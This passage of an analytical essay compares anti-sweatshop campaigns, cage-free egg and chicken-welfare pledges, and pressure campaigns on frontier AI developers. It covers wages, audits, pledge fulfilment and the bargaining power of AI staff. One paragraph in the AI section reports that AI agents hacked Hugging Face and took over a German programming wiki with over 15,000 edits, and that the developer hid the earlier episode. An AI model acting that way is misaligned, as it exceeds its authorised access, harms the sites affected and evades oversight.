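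The low-paying plants had to raise wages more to reach the new minimum, which could explain much of this. Harrison and Scorse controlled for how far each plant's wages were from the minimum, and for its size, equipment and workers' education. Wages at exporters and foreign-owned plants in the targeted industries still rose 12 to 17 percentage points more than elsewhere. In the 2005 version, they narrowed the test to districts where the well-known brands had suppliers. Wages there rose 20 to 25 percent more than at other exporting or foreign-owned plants in the same industries. Skilled workers' pay did not show this effect, which counts against the idea that these industries were simply booming.

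The rise in the minimum wage reduced employment by as much as 10 percentage points across manufacturing, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant further job losses from the campaigns. The average exporter in the targeted industries grew from 404 production workers to 766. Demand was increasing, and factory labour made up only about $3.60, or 4 percent, of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the brands had a low cost of conceding.

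Some plants did close. From 1988 to 1999, large exporters in the targeted industries were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely than comparable plants to disappear from the survey in a given year, compared with a normal rate of about 10 percent. The surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the lost jobs. The plants that raised wages most were no more likely to close than others, so it isn't clear that activism caused the closures. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse 2010), again finds large wage gains and no significant effect on employment, along with lower investment and profits. But it reports the higher risk of closure among smaller plants, while the working paper had found it only among those with more than 100 workers, so the evidence on closures seems weaker than the evidence on wages.

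The employment result is also disputed. In *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, Makioka (2021) finds that the campaigns did reduce employment at multinational companies in Indonesia. Makioka argues that earlier research missed this because it did not account for differences between the targeted firms and the comparison firms. This is another case of selection bias, because activists had targeted these industries partly for their low pay, so the targeted plants were unusual from the start.

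Estimates from Bangladesh are much bleaker. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, activists pressed clothing brands into two agreements on factory safety. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of cases chosen to resemble it before the disaster. It estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment jobs by 2017 than this comparison group. These estimates cover everything that followed the collapse, and some buyers might have left Bangladesh even without a campaign. Making buildings safe may also cost a factory far more than raising wages from a very low level.

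The evidence is clearer on how the Indonesian campaigns raised wages than on how they affected jobs. Employers often ignored the minimum wage. In 1995 fewer than 40 percent of domestic firms paid their production workers that much on average, and the fine for breaking the law was about $50. Harrison and Scorse describe an employer who compares the savings from underpaying workers with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Activists increased both the penalty and the chance of being caught for factories that supplied famous brands. When the minimum wage rose, the average plant passed on about half of the increase, while exporters in the targeted industries passed on all of it. Better compliance accounts for all of the exporters' extra wage growth, so the campaigns mainly enforced an existing law.

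## Factory audits and food pledges after a campaign is won

The wage gains in Indonesia came where activists were watching particular factories and could check pay against the minimum wage. Most concessions by clothing brands in the sweatshop campaigns were broader. Brands published codes of conduct, which are rules a factory must follow to keep a brand's orders. Codes typically ban child labour, cap the working week, require at least the legal minimum wage and set standards for fire exits and machinery. Scholars call this arrangement private regulation because companies write and enforce the rules without the state.

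### What factory audits find and miss

A brand enforces its code through audits. An auditor, who may work for the brand or for an inspection company, visits the factory for a day or two, inspects the work areas, compares time sheets with pay records and interviews some of the workers. The factory receives a score and a list of problems to fix by certain dates, and the auditor comes back to check. If nothing improves, the brand can move its orders to another factory.

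Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike had put a lot of money and staff into the programme, but Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results. Conditions improved much more when suppliers also got help to schedule work and raise quality and efficiency. A sewing line that has to redo a tenth of its shirts just before the shipping date will run overtime even if that breaks the code of conduct, so better quality control may shorten the working week more than another inspection would. However, well-run factories are probably more willing to accept such help, and some might have improved without it.

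Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, found in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) that private regulation had shown little sustained improvement after more than two decades of codes and audits. Part of the difficulty is that the data cannot be trusted, since nearly half of about 40,000 audits by one large inspection company rested on false or unreliable information.

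A factory whose staff work 75 hours a week can keep a second set of time sheets showing 58, and coach its workers on what to tell the auditor. This can make a failing programme look successful. Suppose 30 out of 100 factories break the overtime limit and auditors catch 20 of them. If ten of those 20 then learn to falsify their records, auditors will find only ten violations in the next round, half as many as before, even though 30 factories still break the limit.

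Brands also make it expensive for factories to comply honestly. Their audit staff want shorter working hours, but their buyers want low prices, quick delivery and the freedom to change a design late. If a brand tells a factory in week four of a six-week order that the shirts should be blue, the factory can lose the order, pay for overtime or hide the overtime. In an International Labour Organization survey published in 2017, 39 percent of suppliers said they had accepted orders priced below their production costs. In Baron and Diermeier's models the company that concedes also pays for the change, but here the factory pays most of the cost of a promise for which the brand gets the credit.

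Publishing audit results seems to help somewhat. Better Factories Cambodia, which inspects clothing factories, stopped disclosing individual factories' results for some years and then started again. After disclosure resumed, compliance improved on a set of 21 critical points covering workers' basic rights, but the factories with the worst records showed no clear improvement. *Does Compliance Pay?*, by Distelhorst and Locke, describes several studies that found major labour and environmental violations persisting at exporters under private regulation.

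### The Bangladesh Accord

The collapse of Rana Plaza in April 2013 killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited some of the building's clothing factories, but they were checking compliance with labour codes and did not examine the structure.

The next month, brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. A brand with a code of conduct usually has no legal obligation to anyone if its suppliers break it, but the Accord was a contract. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to agree to terms that let suppliers afford the repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand did not meet its obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration and enforce the award in court. They brought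 cases against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million.

By 2018 factories had fixed more than 80 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, a much better record than audits of working hours and pay have produced. It isn't clear how much the agreement's legal force contributed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to sign and set up their own programme, which gave unions no comparable power. That programme also reported that its suppliers had made most of the repairs. Both programmes followed a disaster that had embarrassed the whole industry, and both dealt with physical defects, which are harder to hide than false time sheets.

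### How campaigners count a kept egg pledge

A cage-free pledge is easier to check than a code of conduct because it commits a company to one change by one date. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups, publishes a yearly count of fulfilled pledges. As of July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89 percent in the previous count, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025). The list covered 1,147 food companies, about 90 of which had not kept their pledge.

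*Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, explains that a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Advocates check the company's website and reports, and sometimes confirm with a supplier or use an outside audit. The 92 percent figure is therefore based largely on companies' own statements.

The share of pledges fulfilled also gives a café chain the same weight as a supermarket. When Betts (2025) posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that it would overstate progress if companies that handle more eggs keep fewer of their promises. Suppose that nine restaurant chains buying a million eggs a year each go cage-free, and a supermarket selling a billion does not. The companies would have fulfilled 90 percent of their pledges, but less than 1 percent of their eggs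 would have switched to cage-free. This concern applies in the United States, where supermarkets sell more than half of all eggs. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, one of the largest chains, missed its 2025 deadline.

The same reader noticed that the yearly counts allow companies different amounts of extra time. The 89 percent figure includes pledges met by April 2024, about four months after the last deadline, while the 92 percent figure includes pledges met by July 2025, seven months after the last deadline for that count. Betts replied that the rate would have risen even with an April cut-off. Neither figure measures how many companies met their pledges on time.

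A company can fully meet a cage-free pledge while still serving eggs from caged hens. Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, has fulfilled its pledge in every market, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026). In Asia, however, only 62 percent of the pledge was met with physical cage-free eggs, and the company also used egg credits. When a company buys a credit, it pays a farm to produce cage-free eggs that someone else will eat. This is as good for hens as buying the eggs directly, provided the farm would otherwise have used cages.

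### The 2025 deadline

Just before the largest group of pledges fell due, Sarfas (2025) wrote in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that the record up to 2024 was a promising sign. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 percent of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier.

Companies did worse on the new pledges than the 64 percent suggests, because that figure includes the older pledges, and companies had by then met 93 percent of those. The Open Wing Alliance had said that more pledges would fall due at the end of 2025 than in all previous years combined. If the old and new groups were the same size, companies had met only about 35 percent of the new pledges, since the average of 93 and 35 is 64.

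| Region | Due by 2024, met by July 2025 | Due by 2025, met by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 96% | 70% |
| Africa | 88% | 62% |
| Asia | 86% | 58% |
| Latin America | 90% | 50% |

Some of the missing pledges are probably just late. The February figures came two months after the deadline, before many companies had published their 2025 results. The share of pledges due by 2023 that had been fulfilled rose from 89 percent to 93 percent over the following year. Companies that set early deadlines may also have been the keenest or had the fewest eggs to replace, so one would expect a lower rate in the last large group.

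Some companies have changed their pledges instead of meeting them. Ten multinationals had pledged to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By November 2026, none had confirmed doing so in Asia, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release that takes its figures from the companies' own reports. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its US hotels complied with its pledge, compared with 0 percent in Greater China. Unilever reported 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, was 7 percent. It has said it will end its commitment to reach 100 percent globally.

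Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. The catering company Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) finds that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not kept that promise.

Campaigners did not always foresee that a company would back away from its pledge. The Humane League once listed Unilever among companies it praised for their progress. Its *Tell Corporate Execs* now names Unilever, Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line, Wyndham Hotels, LSG Group and Le Pain Quotidien as companies that are abandoning their pledges, and says that some of the six quietly removed the deadlines from their websites.

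American food manufacturers have done better. Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's say they now use only cage-free eggs, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). Ohlemeier (2026) reports in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods fell short of pledges they made about a decade ago.

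### Whether pledges or laws moved the hens

A company may keep its pledge because the law requires it to. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. Ten US states have banned battery cages (the small wire cages that most caged hens live in) or restricted the sale of eggs from them. Ohio bans them only on new farms. A restaurant chain in one of the strictest states can report progress on its egg pledge even though it can no longer legally buy other eggs. IHG's figures include hotels in regulated markets and hotels that serve no eggs.

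Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, tried to separate the effect of corporate pledges from that of laws. They followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and tested whether the share of hens in cage-free housing rose as companies in a country made more pledges, after accounting for cage laws and bird flu outbreaks. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as in shoppers' preferences, should not distort the result.

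Each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens in cage-free housing (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). By this estimate, the 16 pledges that Canadian food businesses made in 2017 would raise the country's share by 0.56 points, or about 147,000 hens.

Nearly 500 companies operating in the United States had made pledges by 2022. At the same 0.035 points each, they would account for a rise of about 17 points. The actual share rose from 6 percent in 2015 to about 46 percent, so laws and other causes would have to explain more than half of the increase. The 0.035 figure is an average across 44 countries, however, and may be a poor guide to the United States. Using an earlier model, which Mendez and Peacock summarise, Sarek attributed between 2.1 and 10 points of the American rise up to 2018 to pledges.

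Mendez and Peacock also tested whether the cause ran the other way, with companies making pledges because cage-free eggs were already becoming plentiful. They found no sign of this. Their test used pressure campaigns as an instrument, which assumes that campaigns affect hens only by pushing companies to make pledges. That assumption is open to doubt, because the groups that picket supermarkets also lobby for cage laws and publish footage from farms.

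The study's evidence on laws is weaker. Each extra year under a cage law was associated with a rise of only 0.04 points in cage-free housing, which could easily be chance. Yet countries with a law throughout the period had about 61 points more cage-free housing than countries without one. Few countries changed their laws during those years, so neither number is reliable. The data also end in 2018, long before most of the pledges were due. Mendez and Peacock have moderate confidence in their findings.

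### How many birds a dollar affects

Donors want to know what this work achieves for the money. They can estimate the years of life affected per dollar by multiplying the number of birds the pledges cover, the share of pledges that companies will keep, and how many years sooner the change comes than it would have without a campaign, then dividing by what campaigners spent. For example, if pledges cover 100 million hens, companies keep 60 percent of the pledges, the change comes five years early, and the campaigns cost $20 million, each dollar affects 15 years of hen life. If companies keep only 20 percent, each dollar affects five years.

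Saulius Šimčikas made the best-known estimate of this kind, in Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life*. It covers pledges that all charities won in all countries from 2005 to the end of 2018, and combines laying hens with chickens raised for meat. The range of 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar is Šimčikas's subjective 90 percent confidence interval, so it reflects judgement as well as data. The estimate includes the cost of undercover investigations but leaves out indirect effects, which Šimčikas thinks could be more important.

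A year of life is "affected" if the bird spends it in better conditions. The estimate doesn't measure how much better they are, and a hen outside a cage may still live in a crowded shed. An average over past campaigns also doesn't show how much an additional dollar would achieve. Šimčikas later described a more detailed, unpublished estimate, which included reforms won through legislation. It came to 65 years per dollar for 2019 and 2020, and about two and a half times that for 2016 to 2018. The figure may have fallen because campaigners won over the most willing companies first.

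According to Faunalytics, by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of the commitments due in 2025 or earlier under the main welfare pledge for chickens raised for meat. At least 350 more companies have deadlines in 2026.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

That pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment, requires food companies to buy chicken from farms that give the birds more space, natural light, and things to perch on and peck at. The birds must also be killed by a more humane method, and outside auditors must check compliance. The hardest term to meet is the switch to slower-growing breeds. Standard breeds grow so fast that many birds develop painful leg and heart problems, but slower-growing birds need more feed to reach the same weight.

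In February 2026 eight British hospitality companies set up the Sustainable Chicken Forum, and the 18 brands they own or franchise, including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Pizza Hut and wagamama, left the Better Chicken Commitment. According to The Grocer, the companies argued that slower-growing breeds threaten their environmental goals. UKHospitality, the industry's trade body, cited "acute chicken supply pressures". Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, said it had already offered companies more time, according to Poultry World's *UK* (2026), so the companies evidently wanted to drop the breed requirement altogether.

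Two months later The Humane League UK, which had campaigned for the pledge, published a review of its own work. *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* (Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, 2026) compares British chicken farming in 2026 and in 2017, when the group began work there.

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 kg of bird per square metre in about 95% of production | 30 kg per square metre in about 80% |
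| Natural light and enrichment | None for the vast majority | About 95% of chickens |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |
| Chickens killed per year | About 1 billion | Over 1.2 billion |

Most British chickens now have the space and light that the pledge called for, but about nine in ten are still fast-growing breeds. The number of fast-growing birds has risen from roughly 955 million a year to more than 1 billion because production has grown.

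These figures cover British farming as a whole, so they can't show whether the companies that signed the pledge kept it. Supermarkets accounted for most of the change in space per chicken. Open Philanthropy's *Ten big wins in 2024 for farmed animals* describes a separate promise by almost all of Britain's largest retailers to reduce crowding for about 350 million chickens. The Humane League UK puts the number now affected at about 900 million. Company reports are less encouraging. In a 2025 survey described in Retail Insight Network's *European hotels and retailers advance on chicken welfare commitments*, 76 companies reported progress, but only ten had fully complied on natural light and nine on enrichment.

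The Humane League UK believes that the improvements would probably not have happened without sustained campaigning. That is plausible, but the group is judging its own work and offers no comparison with a country where nobody campaigned.

Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates write that the group was too optimistic about how fast companies would change, especially on breed, and should have been more cautious about copying its egg campaigns. British activists had campaigned against cages since the 1960s, so shoppers already knew what a battery cage was, but few had heard of fast-growing chickens. Companies found it harder to report on six criteria than on one, and some discovered that they didn't know where their chicken came from. The group says it should have started checking on companies much earlier. The chicken industry was also a stronger opponent than the egg industry, with about three times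 the budget.

Through the forum, companies acted together to escape a costly demand, as the economic models suggested they might. If Nando's had left alone, campaigners could have singled it out, and its competitors might have gained from looking better. By leaving on the same day, the eight companies shared the criticism and helped one another argue that the pledge itself was at fault.

### Why companies kept some promises and broke others

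Higher production costs don't fully explain why companies did so much better on eggs than on meat. Faunalytics estimates that costs rise by at least 8 to 19 percent for cage-free eggs and 6 to 22 percent for chicken that meets the Better Chicken Commitment, ranges that overlap almost entirely. But the increase matters far more to a company whose main product is chicken. PepsiCo uses eggs as a small ingredient and can reformulate some products to use fewer of them, while KFC can't do the same with chicken. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the cost of conceding depends on the company's business as well as on the animal.

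Many companies that miss their cage-free egg deadlines blame supply, and in the United States this is partly true. One researcher estimated that about 75 percent of hens would have to be cage-free for companies to meet all their pledges due by 2025, but only 46 percent were. Some companies would have been unable to buy enough cage-free eggs even if all of them had tried their hardest.

But the companies are partly responsible for the shortage. Egg producers have to build or convert sheds before they can sell cage-free eggs, and they have little reason to do so until a buyer commits to an order. *Farm animal welfare and producer profitability* models retailers' switch to cage-free purchasing and finds that producers' profits should fall, other things being equal. A promise to buy in ten years, with no contract or agreed price, gives a farmer little protection against lower profits. In a survey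 of 37 American egg producers, none expected cage-free eggs to be persistently scarce in 2025 or 2026, although 46 percent expected brief shortages.

Some hotel groups have also bought cage-free eggs in countries where other companies say they are hard to find. Hilton reports that cage-free eggs make up all the eggs used by its managed hotels in the Philippines and over 95 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. Accor reports that 80 percent of its hotels in Thailand serve only cage-free eggs. A food manufacturer might still be unable to buy millions of cheap cage-free eggs in these countries, but another hotel company could not easily claim that there are none.

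The Dutch chicken industry got around the breed problem. In 2012 several large retailers decided to stop selling conventional chicken, and the industry then changed rapidly and completely, according to Mendez and Peacock. Faunalytics reports that it now meets a higher standard than the Better Chicken Commitment. When all the large retailers switch together, none loses customers to a cheaper competitor, and farmers can be sure of a market.

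Customers also need to be able to tell the products apart. Egg boxes in the European Union have had to state how the hens were kept since 2004, but chicken labels seldom show how fast the bird grew. In a January 2026 survey of 754 people by The Humane League UK, 83 percent said chicken welfare matters to what they buy, but only 37 percent said they knew about fast-growing breeds, and the group thinks even that figure is an overestimate. Excluding people who had said they were unaware of the issue, 17 percent said they tried to avoid buying such birds.

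A company has less to lose from breaking a promise that its customers have never heard of. In one American survey, 46 percent of a grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise, but in another, 56 percent of egg buyers didn't know whether their store had made one. People also tend to overstate in surveys how much they will give up for animals, so the real loss of sales would probably be smaller.

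Where the law already requires a change, companies have little to gain by abandoning their pledge. Unilever and Kraft Heinz have kept their egg pledges for Europe and North America, where many cage laws apply, and dropped or weakened them elsewhere. Europe and North America also have the most cage-free farms and the most active campaigners, so the laws don't fully explain the difference. A proposed law gives companies less reason to keep a pledge. The British supermarket Farmfoods went back on its pledge to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2025 even though the government was pursuing a ban, according to The Humane League UK.

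Elsewhere, someone has to keep asking companies whether they are fulfilling their pledges. Three-quarters of the companies that promised to meet the Better Chicken Commitment by 2025 or earlier have published nothing about their progress, so it is hard for campaigners to tell which are slow and which have given up. Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest grocery company in the United States, postponed its 2025 deadline for cage-free eggs and became the target of a new campaign. It then agreed to go cage-free by 2032, seven years later than it had first promised.

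## Why AI developers differ from consumer brands as targets

Agreeing to hold back a model affects an AI developer's main product, so it is more like KFC changing its chicken than PepsiCo changing its eggs. The developer's competitors may also keep selling their own models. Egg campaigns may therefore be a poor guide to how AI developers will respond to pressure.

### The bounded-cost argument

Tyler Johnston raised this objection in 2023 in reply to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay urged AI safety groups to copy animal-welfare campaigns, which had won about 3,000 corporate policies in a decade. Johnston had recently left corporate campaigning at The Humane League to look into similar work on AI, and later founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

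In Johnston's experience, companies mostly decided as they do in Baron and Diermeier's model, by comparing what the campaign would cost them with what conceding would cost. A food company can start buying cage-free eggs within months and pay a low double-digit percentage more for that one ingredient. Because this cost is small and bounded, even a moderate campaign can cost the company more.

A company that falls behind in AI might lose its whole market. Johnston's example was Google, which held more than 90 percent of web search and still reacted with alarm when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. If developers are right about what leading in AI is worth, campaigners would have to threaten an enormous loss to win any safeguard that slowed a developer down. Johnston suspected that bad publicity had failed to slow the oil industry for the same reason.

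Anthropic's finances in 2026 fit the argument. Its planned share offering could value it at close to $2 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). That is the most its owners could lose, and no advocacy group could threaten anything near it. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A campaign that cost it $100 million in legal fees and cancelled subscriptions would use up less than 0.1 percent of that.

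Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. This suggests that the company would fight hard against a demand to stop automating research. It doesn't prove that a short delay would ruin Anthropic, because companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus.

### Delay, cheap demands and diversified companies

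The essay's author replied that a company in a race also has more to lose from disruption. If falling a few months behind is so damaging, a campaign that can cause such a delay is a powerful threat. Johnston came to agree, and within weeks was "much less certain" that no campaign could harm a developer enough.

Whether the reply works depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that each month of delay costs the company L and that meeting the demand would take d months. Fighting the campaign would cost c months, because researchers leave or executives lose time, plus a fixed sum F in legal fees and lost sales. The company gives in if

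cL + F ≥ dL

In a slow-moving industry where each month of delay costs the developer $10 million (L), a demand that takes two months to meet costs $20 million. A campaign that does $100 million of financial harm (F) outweighs that without causing any delay. If L is $5 billion, the same demand costs $10 billion, and the campaign must also cause at least 1.98 months of delay. The race therefore makes ordinary financial harm almost irrelevant, and campaigners have to delay the developer for about as long as their demand would. Losing key researchers might do that, but a picket outside the office probably wouldn't. Neither side of the exchange gave an example of a campaign that had delayed an AI developer.

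Many demands would hardly slow a developer. Johnston acknowledged that the objection assumes meaningful safeguards are costly, and hoped friendly advice would be enough to persuade developers to adopt any that weren't. That seems optimistic, since cage-free eggs were also cheap and many food companies still didn't switch to them until they faced a campaign.

Anthropic has treated easy and difficult steps differently. In September 2026 its chief executive committed the company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei also called for slower progress in AI capabilities, but made limits on speed depend on coordination between companies, some of it with government support. By then Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will not slow down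 alone.

A developer loses much less by slowing down if its competitors slow down too. The Dutch supermarkets were in a similar position when they all stopped selling conventional chicken. The bounded-cost argument is therefore much stronger against a campaign to slow one company than against a campaign to slow the whole industry.

The essay also suggested that diversified companies might be easier targets. Research on anti-abortion boycotts indicated that boycotting everything a company sells may disrupt supply more than boycotting one type of product. By that reasoning, a failure of the Bing chatbot exposes Microsoft's whole business, whereas OpenAI has little besides ChatGPT to expose. But a concession from Microsoft may not be the one campaigners need most. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic, a specialist, as currently winning the race.

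### Competitors, customers and standards

Only six companies signed the Joint Commitment, whereas the Open Wing Alliance's list of egg pledges covered 1,147. Egorov and Harstad's reasoning implies that a boycott is harder to organise where customers have few alternatives. But the similarity of the suppliers' products matters more than the number of suppliers. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic's eventual lead over its competitors will be less than a month. If that is right, customers who switched would lose very little.

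The small size of the AI industry creates a different problem for campaigners, who eventually have to win over even the most reluctant developers. An animal-welfare group can do a lot of good by targeting the companies that are easiest to persuade, since about nine-tenths of the hens benefit if nine out of ten equally large food companies go cage-free. But if five of six frontier developers adopt a safeguard and the sixth builds a dangerous system without it, the five may have prevented very little.

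Developers also sell much of their product to businesses, which may seem less sensitive to public opinion than shoppers. In a 2024 discussion of the Midas Project's launch, Johnston said that animal-welfare campaigns had done best with foodservice companies, which run canteens for hospitals and universities. Such companies have few customers, and losing one can mean losing a contract worth millions. Johnston also cited a tracker that listed 586 animal-welfare commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. A commenter who had argued that these campaigns worked only on companies that sell to consumers conceded the point.

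The example may not fully apply to AI developers. A university can easily ask two caterers whether their eggs are cage-free, but it would struggle to work out which of two AI models is safer. Its students would also have to care enough to complain.

In 2023 Johnston thought AI campaigners had nothing specific to demand. A group that wanted outside audits couldn't say what the audits should test, who should carry them out or which models they should cover. Companies like vague demands because they can promise to care about safety without exposing themselves to any liability.

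Animal-welfare groups faced the same difficulty with slower-growing chickens, since they didn't know which breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. Johnston wanted a similar body for AI, which would approve tests from several evaluators so that a developer didn't have to commit to one of them forever. The gap has since narrowed, because campaigners can already hold large developers to California's law and will be able to demand compliance with the Joint Commitment's minimum standards, even if they would have preferred stricter ones.

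### Uncertain harms, governments and sympathetic founders

Activists cannot film human extinction from AI the way they can film a hen in a cage, and the usual evidence for that risk is expert opinion. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, for example, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent.

By 2026 campaigners could also point to incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face hack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but thinks a similar swarm of more capable agents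 could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Campaigners therefore still have to argue that much worse incidents will follow, and they depend heavily on developers to disclose what happens inside their systems.

Governments have a strategic interest in AI that they never had in battery cages. Amodei argues that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian powers may control it. A government that agrees may shield a developer from pressure to slow down, or punish it for restricting what officials can do with its models. Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). State interest can also help campaigners. In Indonesia, activists were most effective at enforcing a minimum wage that the government had already raised.

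Campaigners normally have to convince executives that an issue matters, but several AI executives already agree that it does. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Campaigners can quote such statements back to the executives who made them. Anthropic's prospectus also lists damage to Amodei's reputation as a risk to investors. Executives who share the campaigners' fears may also be more willing to concede.

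Executives give up nothing by agreeing, however, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean it. Karpf argues that even genuine concern is no reason to let the industry police itself, given the money at stake. Anthropic expects a potential market of $30 trillion.

Concerned founders can also defend a refusal on safety grounds. They say that if they slow down, a less careful company will take the lead. A supermarket can hardly defend buying eggs from caged hens by arguing that a crueller supermarket would otherwise sell more of them. If a founder sincerely believes the argument about AI, threatening the company with greater losses won't answer it, though a credible plan to slow its competitors might.

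### Staff as a source of leverage

A restaurant chain can replace the employees who buy its eggs, but AI developers compete for a much smaller pool of researchers, many of whom worry about what they are building. The commenter who doubted that campaigns could sway business suppliers also guessed that AI companies care more than food companies about losing employees to competitors, and less about their public image.

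The most direct evidence comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this passage and worries that some candidates may cite the practice only to impress Anthropic. Amodei also has an interest in the story because it supports Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Even if his account is accurate, recruits can exert this kind of pressure only when one employer is visibly better than another.

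In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories demanded nothing from their employers and didn't threaten to leave. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so the statement resembles joint lobbying by staff and management more than a labour dispute.

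Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that his colleagues see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not accuse them of faking their safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed but stayed in his job. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

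Amodei announced the access for outside evaluators less than a week after Coxon resigned. His essay gives two reasons for acting other than the resignation, the accelerating pace of AI research and the Hugging Face incident, though a company would be reluctant to admit that it had yielded to a departing employee. Such an arrangement would have been hard to plan in a few days, so the work had probably begun earlier. The resignation may have affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.

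Coxon was leaving the industry and named no concession that would have kept him, so he wasn't bargaining. Employees gain bargaining power when their employer believes that many of them will leave unless it meets a particular demand.

OpenAI conceded less when David Robinson, who had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, quit and published an essay on 3 October calling the company's culture broken. In the reply quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), OpenAI made no new commitment and said it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

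Two days earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company as saying they had broken its rules. Washenko's (2026) *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* reports that the three had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group. Whether or not OpenAI was right, the case is likely to make other employees more careful about talking to watchdog groups, which need inside information to check whether developers keep their promises.

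Anthropic's staff also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. But employees who hold shares might not vote for a safety measure that lowered the company's value, because they would lose money.

### The three industries compared

In the table, D marks points that rest on data or documents, and A marks points that rest on argument.

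| Factor | Egg buyers | Clothing brands | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of conceding | Production costs rise by at least 8–19%, often for a minor ingredient (D) | Factory labour was about 4% of the cost of a $90 shoe (D) | Low for outside access, possibly huge for slowing down alone (A) |
| Number of companies | 1,147 with pledges due by 2024 (D) | More than 200 in the Bangladesh Accord (D) | Six in the Joint Commitment (D) |
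| Value of winning over only some companies | Grows with the number of eggs switched (A) | Grows with the number of factories covered (A) | May be small if one developer refuses (A) |
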